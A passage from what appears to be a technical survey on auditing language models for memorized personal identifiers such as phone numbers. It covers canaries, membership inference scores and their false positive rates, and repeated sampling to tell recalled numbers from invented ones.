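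The signal from a single string was weak. For Pythia-12B, which trained on the Pile, the simplest score ranked the real string above a generated one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 72% for strings from GitHub code and 50% for those from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A test that combined several scores for 100 strings at a time correctly identified every collection that the models had trained on and wrongly flagged none of the others.

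This method only works if the alternatives follow exactly the same rules as the real strings. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated mismatched alternatives, for example with different capitalization, they got false positives.

US Social Security numbers issued since June 2011 might qualify, because the agency assigns them at random. The evaluator would have to start from the person's number rather than from the model's output, and compare it only with numbers that were still available when the agency issued it. Older numbers do not qualify, because their area numbers depend on the state. Maryland has 9 of the 898 possible area numbers, so a model that has learned to rank Maryland's numbers first will give any of them an exposure of at least 6.6 bits. This is unlikely to have affected Carlini and colleagues' Enron results, since a model would learn little about state codes from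 one employee's emails, but a model trained on the web could easily learn them.

Phone numbers have the same problem because operators assign them in blocks. The problem is worse for email addresses, because a real address would easily outrank addresses with random letters before the @ even if the model had never seen the real one.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, faced this difficulty with models that predict where a person will go next. Any real journey would rank above a random list of places, because the random list is implausible as a journey. They therefore compared each journey in the training data with realistic alternatives, either taken from people with similar habits or built from the same person's other movements. The number of alternatives varied by person, and ranking first scores 4 bits among 16 journeys but 10 bits among 1,024, so they also reported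 the rank divided by the number of alternatives.

In some settings, Kouam and colleagues found strong signs of memorization for up to 85% of the journeys in the training data. But the chance bound does not cover these scores. For two of their three kinds of test, they put the most typical journey from each group into the training data, and a model may rank a typical journey highly without having memorized it. They also found no correlation between these scores and the ordinary canary exposure of the same models, so a model with low canary exposure could still reveal where real people go.

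### Planted codes in fine-tuning

In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Unmasking the Secret Code* how much a canary's score depends on how the developer plants it. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, by training it further on example conversations in which it sorted bank customers' questions by topic. In each canary, the model's reply also contained a customer's name and a random four-digit reference code. The customer's message either showed the code or had it blanked out.

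The researchers then hid the code and ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum exposure was 13.3 bits. These are the median scores when the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, stayed constant:

| Code in the customer's message | Copies | Other conditions | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 64 | | Below 1.2 |
| Blanked out | 16 | | 13.3 |
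| Blanked out | 4 | All canaries had four copies | 3.4 |
| Blanked out | 4 | Other canaries had different numbers of copies | 13.3 |
| Blanked out | 8 | Early in training | 3.7 |
| Blanked out | 8 | Late in training | 13.3 |

When the code was visible, the model learned to copy it from the message and didn't need to memorize it. If the researchers put a different code in the message, the model copied that one every time. Similarly, a model that a company fine-tunes on support conversations may memorize very little where customers type their own account numbers and the agent repeats them, but much more where the agent looks up the number and only the reply contains it. A canary planted in one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence of how much the model memorizes from the other.

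The effect of timing depended on the learning rate. When the rate fell during training, as it often does in practice, canaries inserted late had an exposure of only 1.3 bits, compared with 8.8 bits for those inserted early.

The effect of other canaries is harder to explain. With four copies of a code, the median exposure was 3.4 bits in one run and the maximum in another. So a developer who finds that four copies of a canary are safe can't conclude that four copies of a real account number are too. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their scores do not measure the risk to real private records.

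They also tested models that read screenshots, with longer codes such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. That format allows about 8.8 trillion codes, or 43 bits, but the researchers ranked each canary among only 20,000. The highest possible score was therefore 14.3 bits. A code with that score ranked above 19,999 alternatives but might not rank first among all 8.8 trillion.

### Planted biographies in Hubble

Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training, so its results may not carry over. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text in the original training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For every main model with planted text, they also trained one without it, which can serve as a reference model.

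The planted text included made-up biographies, each with an email address and a UUID, a long random identifier that software uses to label records. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each biography to include, from 0 to 256. They tested the models by asking them to fill in a missing detail or choose it from a list of candidates.

With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset got nearly all the details right when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but did much worse when it contained only the name. A test that prompts with the original text may therefore find a memorized email address that someone who knows only the person's name would not get.

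The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. The final model did not retain biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while those in the last quarter left the strongest traces. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early, but the OpenAI results show that late data can leave the weaker trace, depending on the learning rate.

Models memorized some kinds of personal detail differently from others, notably occupations, email addresses and UUIDs. A UUID canary may therefore be a poor guide to how models memorize email addresses, even in the same document.

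Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of identical copies. With many versions, the larger model supplied details from the name alone better than the model trained on identical copies. A phone number that appears on many differently worded pages may be easier to extract from a model than one that appears equally often on identical pages.

### Canaries that are easier or harder to learn than real records

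Developers who plant random strings and find little memorization may be using the wrong strings. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that people who attack models find the data that is easiest to extract, while random canaries are not especially easy to memorize. They took ordinary passages, added one unexpected token to each, and fine-tuned ten models on them. They then measured how many of the planted passages a test could identify at a false positive rate of 1%. These are the results for two of the models:

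| Added token | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 44.2% |
| Rare in the training data | 15.0% | 49.6% |
| Part of an unlikely pair | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| New to the model | 49.6% | 28.2% |

The new tokens made the largest difference for the Qwen model but did worse than random ones for the Llama model. In these tests, the models learned to predict only the added token. When they had to predict the whole passage, as in original training, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.8% for random tokens and 13.2% for new ones.

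Panda and colleagues were looking for the worst case, which is useful for testing a privacy guarantee. But a new token is a poor stand-in for a phone number, because phone numbers consist of digits, which are among the most common tokens. A random number in an unrelated sentence may also be a poor stand-in, because a real number often appears beside the same name in hundreds of email signatures, which gives the model more chances to learn it.

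*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) suggests that canaries resembling the private data may better reassure people that data like theirs is safe. To test whether a model memorizes phone numbers in email signatures, a developer could plant random numbers in made-up signatures and repeat them a realistic range of times. If the developer will publish only text that the model generates, the canaries may need a different design, because Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that canaries made for testing models work less well on synthetic text.

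### Access and tokens

Whoever runs a canary test must put the number in the training data before training starts. For a finished model, the evaluator can only use random strings that were already in its training data. An outsider could hide random numbers in web pages and wait for an AI company to collect them, as Zhang and colleagues propose. But the outsider would not know how many copies survived the company's filters, so a low score could mean that the model was never trained on the number.

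The evaluator also needs the log-probability of every candidate, or of a large sample of them, and many commercial services do not provide these values. Asking the model for the number many times is a weak substitute, because a canary can rank first among a billion candidates and still be very unlikely to appear.

Even with full access, the result depends on how the model splits digits into tokens. One model may split 612345678 into nine single digits and another into three groups of three. Adding spaces, as in 612 345 678, changes the tokens. A number may rank first in the form that appeared in the training data and much lower in another, so the evaluator should score all candidates in the original form. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote their codes with commas, as in 2,8,9,3, to make each digit a separate token.

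Digit groups that are common elsewhere, such as 199 and 202 at the start of years, can also make a number more likely. This only adds noise to a canary's rank, because the developer drew the number without regard to the tokens, but it can raise a real phone number's rank even if the model never saw that number.

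## Membership inference on short formatted strings

A developer who planted no canaries can still use membership inference to try to find out whether a model trained on a particular phone number. The evaluator computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a piece of text, and calls the text a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The method requires log-probabilities but not the training data, so it suits an outsider who has only the model's weights. Most tests of this kind score whole passages, and they work much less well on a nine-digit number in the middle of a page.

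### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token:

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss suggests membership. But some text, such as the number 123456789, has a low loss because it is easy to predict. The other scores are designed to correct for this.

The compression-adjusted score is L(x) / zlib(x), where zlib(x) is the size of the text after zlib compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so the division makes it look less like a member. The adjustment hardly helps distinguish one phone number from another, because two random numbers of the same length compress to about the same size.

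The neighbourhood score is the loss of the original text minus the average loss of slightly altered copies. If the original is much more likely than the copies, the model may have learned that exact wording.

Min-K% ignores the easy tokens. It averages only over *E*, the K% of tokens with the lowest probability:

Min-K%(x) = −(1/|E|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), for tᵢ in E

The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few very surprising tokens, whereas training text contains fewer. A later version, Min-K%++, first compares each token with the alternatives at the same position:

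zᵢ = (log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over every token the model could write next, weighted by how likely each one is. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the per-token values. It can be unreliable on random digits, because if the model gives all ten digits almost the same probability, σᵢ is close to zero and tiny differences between digits produce large scores.

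### Models trained with and without the record

The simplest way to use a reference model is to subtract its loss:

L(x; model under test) − L(x; reference model)

The likelihood ratio test replaces the single reference model with many. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, train a set of models on random selections of the data, so that some models see the record and others do not. They compute the record's loss in each model and fit a normal distribution to each group. They then check which distribution better explains the loss in the model under test:

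Λ = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x)

Suppose the record is a Spanish mobile number, and the total loss over its last eight digits averages 18 in models that never saw it and 5 in models that did, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 8, the likelihood ratio is about 87,000 to 1 in favour of membership. The exact figure depends on how well a normal curve describes rare losses, but the two averages are far enough apart that there would be little doubt the model had seen the number.

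Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used the same two groups of models to measure how much a record changes the model:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x when trained with x − average accuracy on x when trained without x

One study trained 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model saw a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. A document's score is the difference in accuracy between these two groups, where accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's most likely choice is correct. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Two articles about stock options, written from one template, scored 0.04, because the models could learn the template from other copies. When the score is close to zero, the likelihood ratio test can barely distinguish documents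 a model was trained on from those it was not.

The results of both methods depend on what the evaluator removes from the training data. If a phone number appears on 50 pages and the evaluator removes one of them, models trained without that page still learn the number from the other 49. The page's score will be near zero even if the model produces the number every time. To test the number, the evaluator has to remove every page that contains it.

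Training so many models takes far too much compute when the models are large. The ratio from Tiwari and colleagues, which compares a string's probability after its original text with its probability after random text, requires only the model under test. They compared it with counterfactual memorization on 50 names from Wikipedia text, together with the words before them, training a small model without each name. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half of the variation in counterfactual memorization. An evaluator could use it to sort a large batch of strings, but not to decide whether a single disputed number was memorized.

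### How to judge a membership test

A membership test's error rates depend on the threshold the evaluator chooses. A more lenient threshold flags more members but also more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (the share of members flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of non-members flagged) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

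Carlini, Chien and colleagues show why average accuracy can mislead. A test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, but only the first test exposes anyone.

Carlini and colleagues tested the loss score on an image classifier. It correctly separated members from non-members about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members, it was right every time, but among the 1% with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. A low false positive rate matters for identifiers because a model can write hundreds of invented numbers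 for every one it recalls.

### Results on ordinary text

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), the answer was mostly no. The researchers tested five scores on Pythia models, with passages of up to 200 words from the Pile. The non-members came from the part of the Pile that its creators had held back from training. These are the AUROC values for the model with 12 billion parameters:

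| Score | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, with newer non-members | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Compression-adjusted | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Reference model | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

GitHub was the only source where any score exceeded 0.6 under fair conditions. The middle column shows how an unfair comparison inflates the results. Its members were Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 and its non-members were from August 2023 or later, so a score could separate them based on new topics and names. Several earlier studies had reported AUROC values above 0.7 with non-members chosen by date.

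Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. First, developers train large models on enormous collections and usually pass over each document about once, so each document has only a slight effect on the model. Second, members and non-members share a lot of wording. In the held-back Wikipedia articles, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data.

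Choosing a reference model was also a problem. Most of the candidates worked badly, and combining them did not help. A good reference model should be trained on text that is similar to the tested model's training data but hardly overlaps with it. However, developers all collect text from the same web, so a phone number in a public directory is probably in both models' training data.

Duan and colleagues did not run the likelihood ratio test, so a stronger test might still have succeeded. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each test used 128 reference models. After one pass over the data, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by model size. When they trained a 140-million-parameter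 model for ten passes, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

These results are close to an upper limit on what an outsider could achieve on such models, since an outsider can't train 128 near-copies of the model under test. They do not show what would happen with today's much larger commercial models.

Hayes and colleagues also examined individual records in an experiment where half of all passages were members. Of the 1,000 passages that the test rated most likely to be members, 713 were. For many records, the result was close to chance and could reverse when the researchers changed the order of the training data. Longer passages tended to be easier to detect, so a string as short as a phone number would probably be harder.

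Being able to detect a record also did not mean being able to extract it easily. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 passages and computed how likely it was to write the next 50. Even the easiest passage would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. A positive membership result is therefore weak evidence that the model would ever write the string. An evaluator who starts from a number in a model's output has a different question, which is whether the model memorized that number or invented it.

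### Email addresses in 25 languages

Luo and colleagues ran membership tests alongside their work on prompt clues. They collected about 24,500 passages in 25 languages, half of them from mGPT's training data. Each passage had 50 to 150 tokens around an email address. Six of the eight scores they tried were the loss, compression-adjusted, neighbourhood, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and reference scores. The seventh adjusts for how common each token is, and the eighth is a new kind of neighbourhood score in which the altered copies contain made-up names, email addresses, dates and phone numbers.

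The AUROC values fell between 0.50 and 0.60. Luo and colleagues reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so no result could fall below 0.5. With about 500 members and 500 non-members per language, even a score that couldn't distinguish the two groups would average about 0.515 by this method. The average for English in the 13B model was 0.525.

At a false positive rate of 1%, between 1.3% and 1.7% of the members in the 13B model were detected with the eight scores, compared with about 1% by guessing. The new score, which uses made-up personal details, tied for best at 1.7%. It was the only one designed to focus on the personal details, but it still measured the loss of the whole passage.

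The researchers conclude that existing membership tests are ineffective for personal information in multilingual models, and their results support this. They also take the results as a sign that memorization poses little practical risk. The membership tests alone don't show that, because a passage-level test could fail even if the model had memorized every address.

### Why a passage score misses the number

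A 100-token passage might contain a Spanish mobile number, with one digit per token. Each of the last eight digits has a probability of about 0.1 if the model has not learned the number, and 0.9 if it has learned it well. Memorization then lowers the total loss by 8 × ln(0.9/0.1), or 17.6, but the average loss per token by only 0.18.

Ordinary passages differ from one another by more than that, because some are formulaic and others are full of rare words. If their average losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model has learned nothing else from the passage, the loss score has an AUROC of 0.60 and finds 2.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. Both figures are only slightly better than Luo and colleagues' results, even though the model in this example has memorized every number almost perfectly. mGPT got about the same share of email addresses right when it had never seen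 them, which is stronger evidence that it memorized few.

Min-K% does not solve the problem, because it averages only the least likely tokens in a passage. Random digits are often among those tokens in an unseen passage. Once the model has memorized the digits, they drop out of the average and other surprising words replace them.

Identity numbers are even harder to test because much of each number is predictable. If the page already gives a person's region and birth date, only the three-digit serial number in a Chinese identity number can show memorization. Under the same assumptions as before, the AUROC for a 100-token passage falls to 0.54. Even if the evaluator scores only the serial number, perfect memorization can make it at most 1,000 times as likely as under random guessing.

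An evaluator should therefore compute the loss over only the identifier's own tokens and use the surrounding text as the prompt. For the mobile number, the total loss would be about 0.8 if the model had memorized it and about 18 if it had not. A low loss could still come from clues in the prompt or from a digit pattern the model often produces, so the evaluator needs a baseline.

### Non-members that differ only in the number

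The fairest comparison for a passage containing a real identifier is the same passage with a different number. The evaluator makes many copies of the passage, replacing the identifier in each with a newly drawn one and keeping every other word. The surrounding text is then identical in every version, so it cannot be what distinguishes the real number from the replacements.

The twins must follow every rule the model could have learned. For a Spanish identity number, the evaluator draws new digits and recomputes the letter. If the digits 12345678 become 12345679, the letter must change from Z to S. A twin that kept the Z would be invalid, and a model that has learned the rule might assign the original a higher probability for that reason alone. For a phone number, the evaluator keeps the digits that identify the region or operator and redraws the rest. The spacing must also stay the same,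 so that the model splits every version into tokens the same way.

Other text on the page can also make the real number easier to predict. If the passage gives a fax number one digit away from the phone number, the real phone number will score higher than nearly every twin (an invented number in the same format), even if the model never saw the page in training. The evaluator can change the fax number along with the phone number, so that each twin also has a close neighbour in the text. The evaluator must also discard twins that are placeholders and, where the training data can be searched, twins that appear in it.

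It is less clear how different the twins should be, because two studies suggest opposite answers. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often class close neighbours of a training example as members, so the tests can't identify the exact example the developer used. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each training passage with a random one. The loss score then classed none of the altered passages as members, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members.

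The kind of change probably explains much of the difference. A random token in the middle of a sentence is usually nonsense, which raises the loss whether or not the original was memorized, while a changed digit is as plausible as the original one. In Carlini, Liu and colleagues' canary experiment, the number that ranked second differed from the planted one by a single digit, so memorizing a number probably also lowers the loss somewhat on a twin that close. Redrawing all the free digits avoids this, since a random eight-digit string matches the original in fewer than one position on average.

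The altered numbers may belong to real people. The evaluator should use them only inside the test and not publish them.

### Fine-tuned models

Recall should be easier to detect after fine-tuning because the dataset is small, developers often train on it many times, and the model from before fine-tuning can serve as a reference that was not trained on the records.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a membership signal that was visible without an elaborate test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on private German hospital discharge summaries to write the plan for follow-up care. Patients' names appeared in the input but not in the answers the model had to learn. After fine-tuning, the model gave the names' tokens clearly higher probabilities than the original model did, and the probabilities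 varied less.

That result covers only names in the training data, so it is not yet a membership test. A model trained on thousands of German hospital letters may assign higher probability to German surnames after "Herr" or "Frau", including those of patients whose records were not in the training data. To separate this effect from memorization, a hospital could withhold some patients' records from training at random and check whether the probabilities rise less for their names.

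Extraction changed less clearly than probability after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues prompted the 1B model with the 50 tokens before a name plus the name's first letter. The number of correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it, but these covered only 15 different names both times. In the 8B version of Llama, correct completions fell from 83 to 48.

Fine-tuning sometimes also reduced the extraction of dates and postal codes from real records. The original model had never seen the records, so it must have guessed many of the dates and codes from common patterns or the preceding text. An evaluator therefore needs the original model's results before counting a correct short formatted string as recall.

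### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Suppose someone tests a commercial model and gets a strong membership score for their phone number. To support an accusation that the company trained on it, they need the test's false positive rate for that number, which is the share of models trained the same way but without the number that the test would still flag. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can know this rate, because measuring it would mean retraining the model many times with data and methods that the company keeps secret.

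The usual substitute is to run the test on other records known to be non-members, but a low false positive rate on those records does not guarantee a low rate for the one in dispute. A phone number illustrates Zhang, Das and colleagues' argument. Suppose that in half of all training runs without Fernando's number, the model would by chance give it a higher probability than other numbers. The true false positive rate for his number is then 50%. An evaluator who tests thousands of other unused numbers on the single model that exists might still flag none of them and report a rate close to zero.

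The choice of non-members adds a second error. Evaluators often use records that appeared after the company stopped collecting data, because the model cannot have trained on them, but new identifiers can look different from old ones. All US Social Security numbers that begin with 8 date from after June 2011, so a model trained mostly on older numbers may assign them low probability for that reason alone. Taking records from just before and just after the cutoff date makes the two groups more alike, but if the company copied the source website years earlier, as it may have, the supposed members are not in the data either.

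The argument does not affect experiments on models such as Pythia, where researchers know the training data and can count the errors. But an error rate measured on Pythia does not apply to Gemini. Unlike an outsider, Google can search Gemini's training data, so it has little need for a membership test.

A membership test can have a known false positive rate if someone draws the string at random before training, as with a canary, and later ranks it against strings drawn the same way but never used. The test does not have a known rate for a number taken from a model's output, because models mostly generate numbers that already rank above similar alternatives.

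Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept extraction as proof, provided that the accuser fixes the text in advance and the model then writes it. Their rough bound assumes that all plausible outputs are about equally likely:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

For a passage of 50 tokens, there are so many plausible outputs that the bound on the probability of a chance match is practically zero. For a phone number, the bound depends on how much the prompts narrow the possibilities. If a man tries 1,000 prompts to see whether a chatbot gives out his Spanish mobile number, the bound is 1 in 200,000 if all 200 million numbers are plausible, but 1 in 10 if his prompts point to a block of 10,000. Fernando can't use this argument for the first message he received, because nobody had singled out his number before Gemini wrote it.

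### What a positive result is worth

When recalled numbers are rare, most of the numbers that a membership test flags as memorized can be invented, even if the test's error rates are known. In the Enron study, GPT-Neo wrote 939 distinct phone numbers in an average run, of which 15 were on the list of real ones. If the model recalled those 15 and invented the other 924, a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag, on average, 1.5 recalled numbers and about 9 invented ones. Those error rates would be far better than anything Luo and colleagues found.

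The test flags 10% of 15, or 1.5 recalled numbers, and 1% of 924, or about 9 invented ones. Only about one flag in seven is right. In general:

share of flags that are right = TPR × R / (TPR × R + FPR × I)

*R* and *I* are the numbers of recalled and invented strings, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The next table applies the formula to the same 939 numbers:

| Test | Recalled numbers flagged | Invented numbers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
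|---|---|---|---|
| 10% true, 1% false positives | 1.5 | 9.2 | 14% |
| 10% true, 0.1% false positives | 1.5 | 0.9 | 62% |
| 1.7% true, 1% false positives (Luo and colleagues' best) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 3% |
| Guessing, at 1% for both | 0.2 | 9.2 | 1.6% |

The real share of correct flags could be lower than the table suggests. Evaluators usually measure the false positive rate on ordinary non-members, but the model generated the 924 invented numbers, so they tend to have high probabilities. If the test flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, that would be 46 invented numbers, and only 3% of all flags would be correct. But some of the 924 may have been memorized from other parts of the Pile, and flags on those would be correct.

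A weak test can still save work when a slower check follows. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider this use sound because the later check catches the false positives. With the error rates assumed at the start, an evaluator would check about 11 phone numbers instead of 939, but would miss 13 or 14 of the 15 recalled ones.

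## Repeated sampling and signals inside the model

An evaluator can ask a model for the same identifier many times and compare the answers. If the model recalls a pharmacy's phone number, it should give the same digits in separate conversations, even when the question is worded differently, whereas invented digits should vary. This test requires only the model's outputs, so any customer can run it. But models often repeat strings they have invented, and they may produce a weakly learned number only once in thousands of attempts.

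### The chance of seeing a string at least once

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed a measure that takes repeated attempts into account. If one sample produces the string with probability *q*, then *n* independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

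P(at least once in n samples) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To see the string with probability *p*, the evaluator needs at least this many samples:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The table applies both formulas to a Spanish mobile number that starts with 6. The last row is for a model that picks the other eight digits uniformly at random.

| Chance per sample | Seen in 10 samples | Seen in 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
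|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Nearly certain | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | Nearly certain | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.001% | About 300 million |

The model is 10,000 times as likely to produce a number in the third row as random guessing is, so it has probably learned something about that number. But an evaluator who stops after 1,000 samples will usually miss that number.

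If log-probabilities are available, the evaluator can compute *q* directly by multiplying the token probabilities, adjusted for the decoding settings. Hayes and colleagues compared this calculation with 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

Greedy decoding can miss a string that sampling finds easily. In one example, Pythia 12B had to complete a 50-token passage from its training data. Under greedy decoding, it got the first 36 tokens right but missed the 37th because the correct token was only the second most likely. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step instead produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

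Of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Hayes and colleagues also tested phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile. Numbers that appeared more often were easier to extract and showed a wider gap between sampling and greedy decoding. Audit software such as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) now includes the measure.

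With enough attempts, a model might produce a string it never learned. To check this, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on spam emails that were not in its training data. Over 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these unseen passages had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of passages from the Enron emails, which were in the training data.

That result does not apply to phone numbers, which are much shorter than 50 tokens. The model in the earlier example gives the most likely digit at each position a probability of 0.3, so even without memorization, the number made up of those digits would appear about once in 15,000 samples, or about 33 times in 500,000. An evaluator therefore has to compare *q* for the real number with *q* for other numbers in the same format.

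### Measuring agreement

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. The evaluator collects several answers, puts those that mean the same thing in one group, and computes the entropy from the share *p(c)* of answers in each group *c*:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

The grouping matters for sentences, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are the same answer in different words. For an identifier, the evaluator can remove spaces and country codes and compare the exact strings. Suppose ten requests for a shop's phone number produce one number six times, another twice and two others once each. The entropy is 1.57 bits, compared with 0 for ten identical answers and 3.32 for ten different ones. The share of matching pairs, here 16 of 45 or 36%, is easier to interpret.

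Semantic entropy detects invented details only moderately well, even in the kind of text it was designed for. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested it on details such as names in long answers, where it had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.68 for Llama 3.3 70B. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, scored 0.87 and 0.89.

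These tests measure whether a detail is false, which is a different question from whether the model memorized it.

### Models repeat strings they have invented

In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular reports asking Claude Opus 4.6 to "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations at a temperature of 0.7. The same 16-character password appeared 18 times, and there were only 30 different passwords in total. A truly random generator would practically never repeat one. At a temperature of 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, the same password still appeared twice in ten attempts, and at 0 it appeared every time.

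An agreement test would classify that password as recalled. Irregular did not search the training data, so recall is possible, but the other answers suggest that the password came from the model's habits in generating passwords. Many of them are slight variations on that password, and none of the passwords contains the same character twice.

Models differ in how often they repeat themselves exactly. Gemini 3 Flash produced 50 different passwords, though 41 of them began with K or k. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a random four-digit PIN, 50 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving the same one, while most of the others varied. The researchers describe those others as nearly uniform, but 50 draws from 10,000 possible PINs can only show that a model rarely repeats itself.

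The bias is clearest when models pick small numbers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random integer from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of each integer from the models' weights instead of sampling. The study compared 15 base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version was less uniform in all 15 pairs. For Gemma 3 4B and the range 1 to 30, 13.5% of the base model's probability would have to move to other integers to make its choice uniform, compared with 96.6% for the tuned model, which is almost the maximum. When Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer:", it gave 17 a probability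 of 1.000.

Most of the bias came from the models themselves. Discarding the least likely tokens, a common decoding rule, made the typical distribution only slightly less uniform. Many studies of leaked phone numbers, including the Enron tests of Pythia and GPT-Neo, used base models. If Ansari's result extends to longer numbers, a chatbot is more likely than those models to repeat a number it has invented.

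Invented identifiers can also cluster on particular values. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find IP addresses hidden in scrambled code. When the models failed, they mostly gave addresses from the ranges reserved for private networks. These addresses are much like placeholders, since many home and office networks use the same ones.

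A chatbot with tools may give varied answers because it used a random number generator, so an evaluator should record whether it ran code. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers if they use tools or work through a random number algorithm step by step.

### One number for many businesses

Gemini Flash could have invented the repeated number in Fernando's case if it tends to produce the same mobile number each time it generates a fictitious one. None of these studies examined phone numbers, so it is unknown whether the model has this tendency.

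To investigate, an evaluator could ask the model for the numbers of made-up businesses. Suppose the disputed number appears in 4% of answers about real pharmacies and 4% of answers about made-up ones. The model is then using it as a default rather than recalling it as a particular pharmacy's number. If the number appears in 4% of answers about pharmacies in one town and in none of 1,000 answers about other businesses, an old listing is a better explanation.

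A default can come from the training data. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* attributes the preference for 42 to how often it appears there, and a phone number on thousands of template pages could become a default in the same way. The made-up businesses can therefore show whether the model links the number to a business, but not whether it learned the string.

Agreement between models from different companies is stronger evidence that an identifier is real, but different models can also invent the same one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five leading models for code and checked the software packages they named against the official registries. All five invented the same 104 package names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of invented module names in the programming language Rust came from more than one model.

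Package names combine ordinary words in predictable ways, so two models can easily invent the same one. A string of nine digits is harder to predict. When *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* repeated its test with five other model families, their most frequent choices from 1 to 100 were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If models seldom agree on a number in that range, it would be surprising for two companies' models to invent the same phone number independently. They more likely got it from a shared source, such as a page in both training sets or a search result.

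### Recall that depends on the wording

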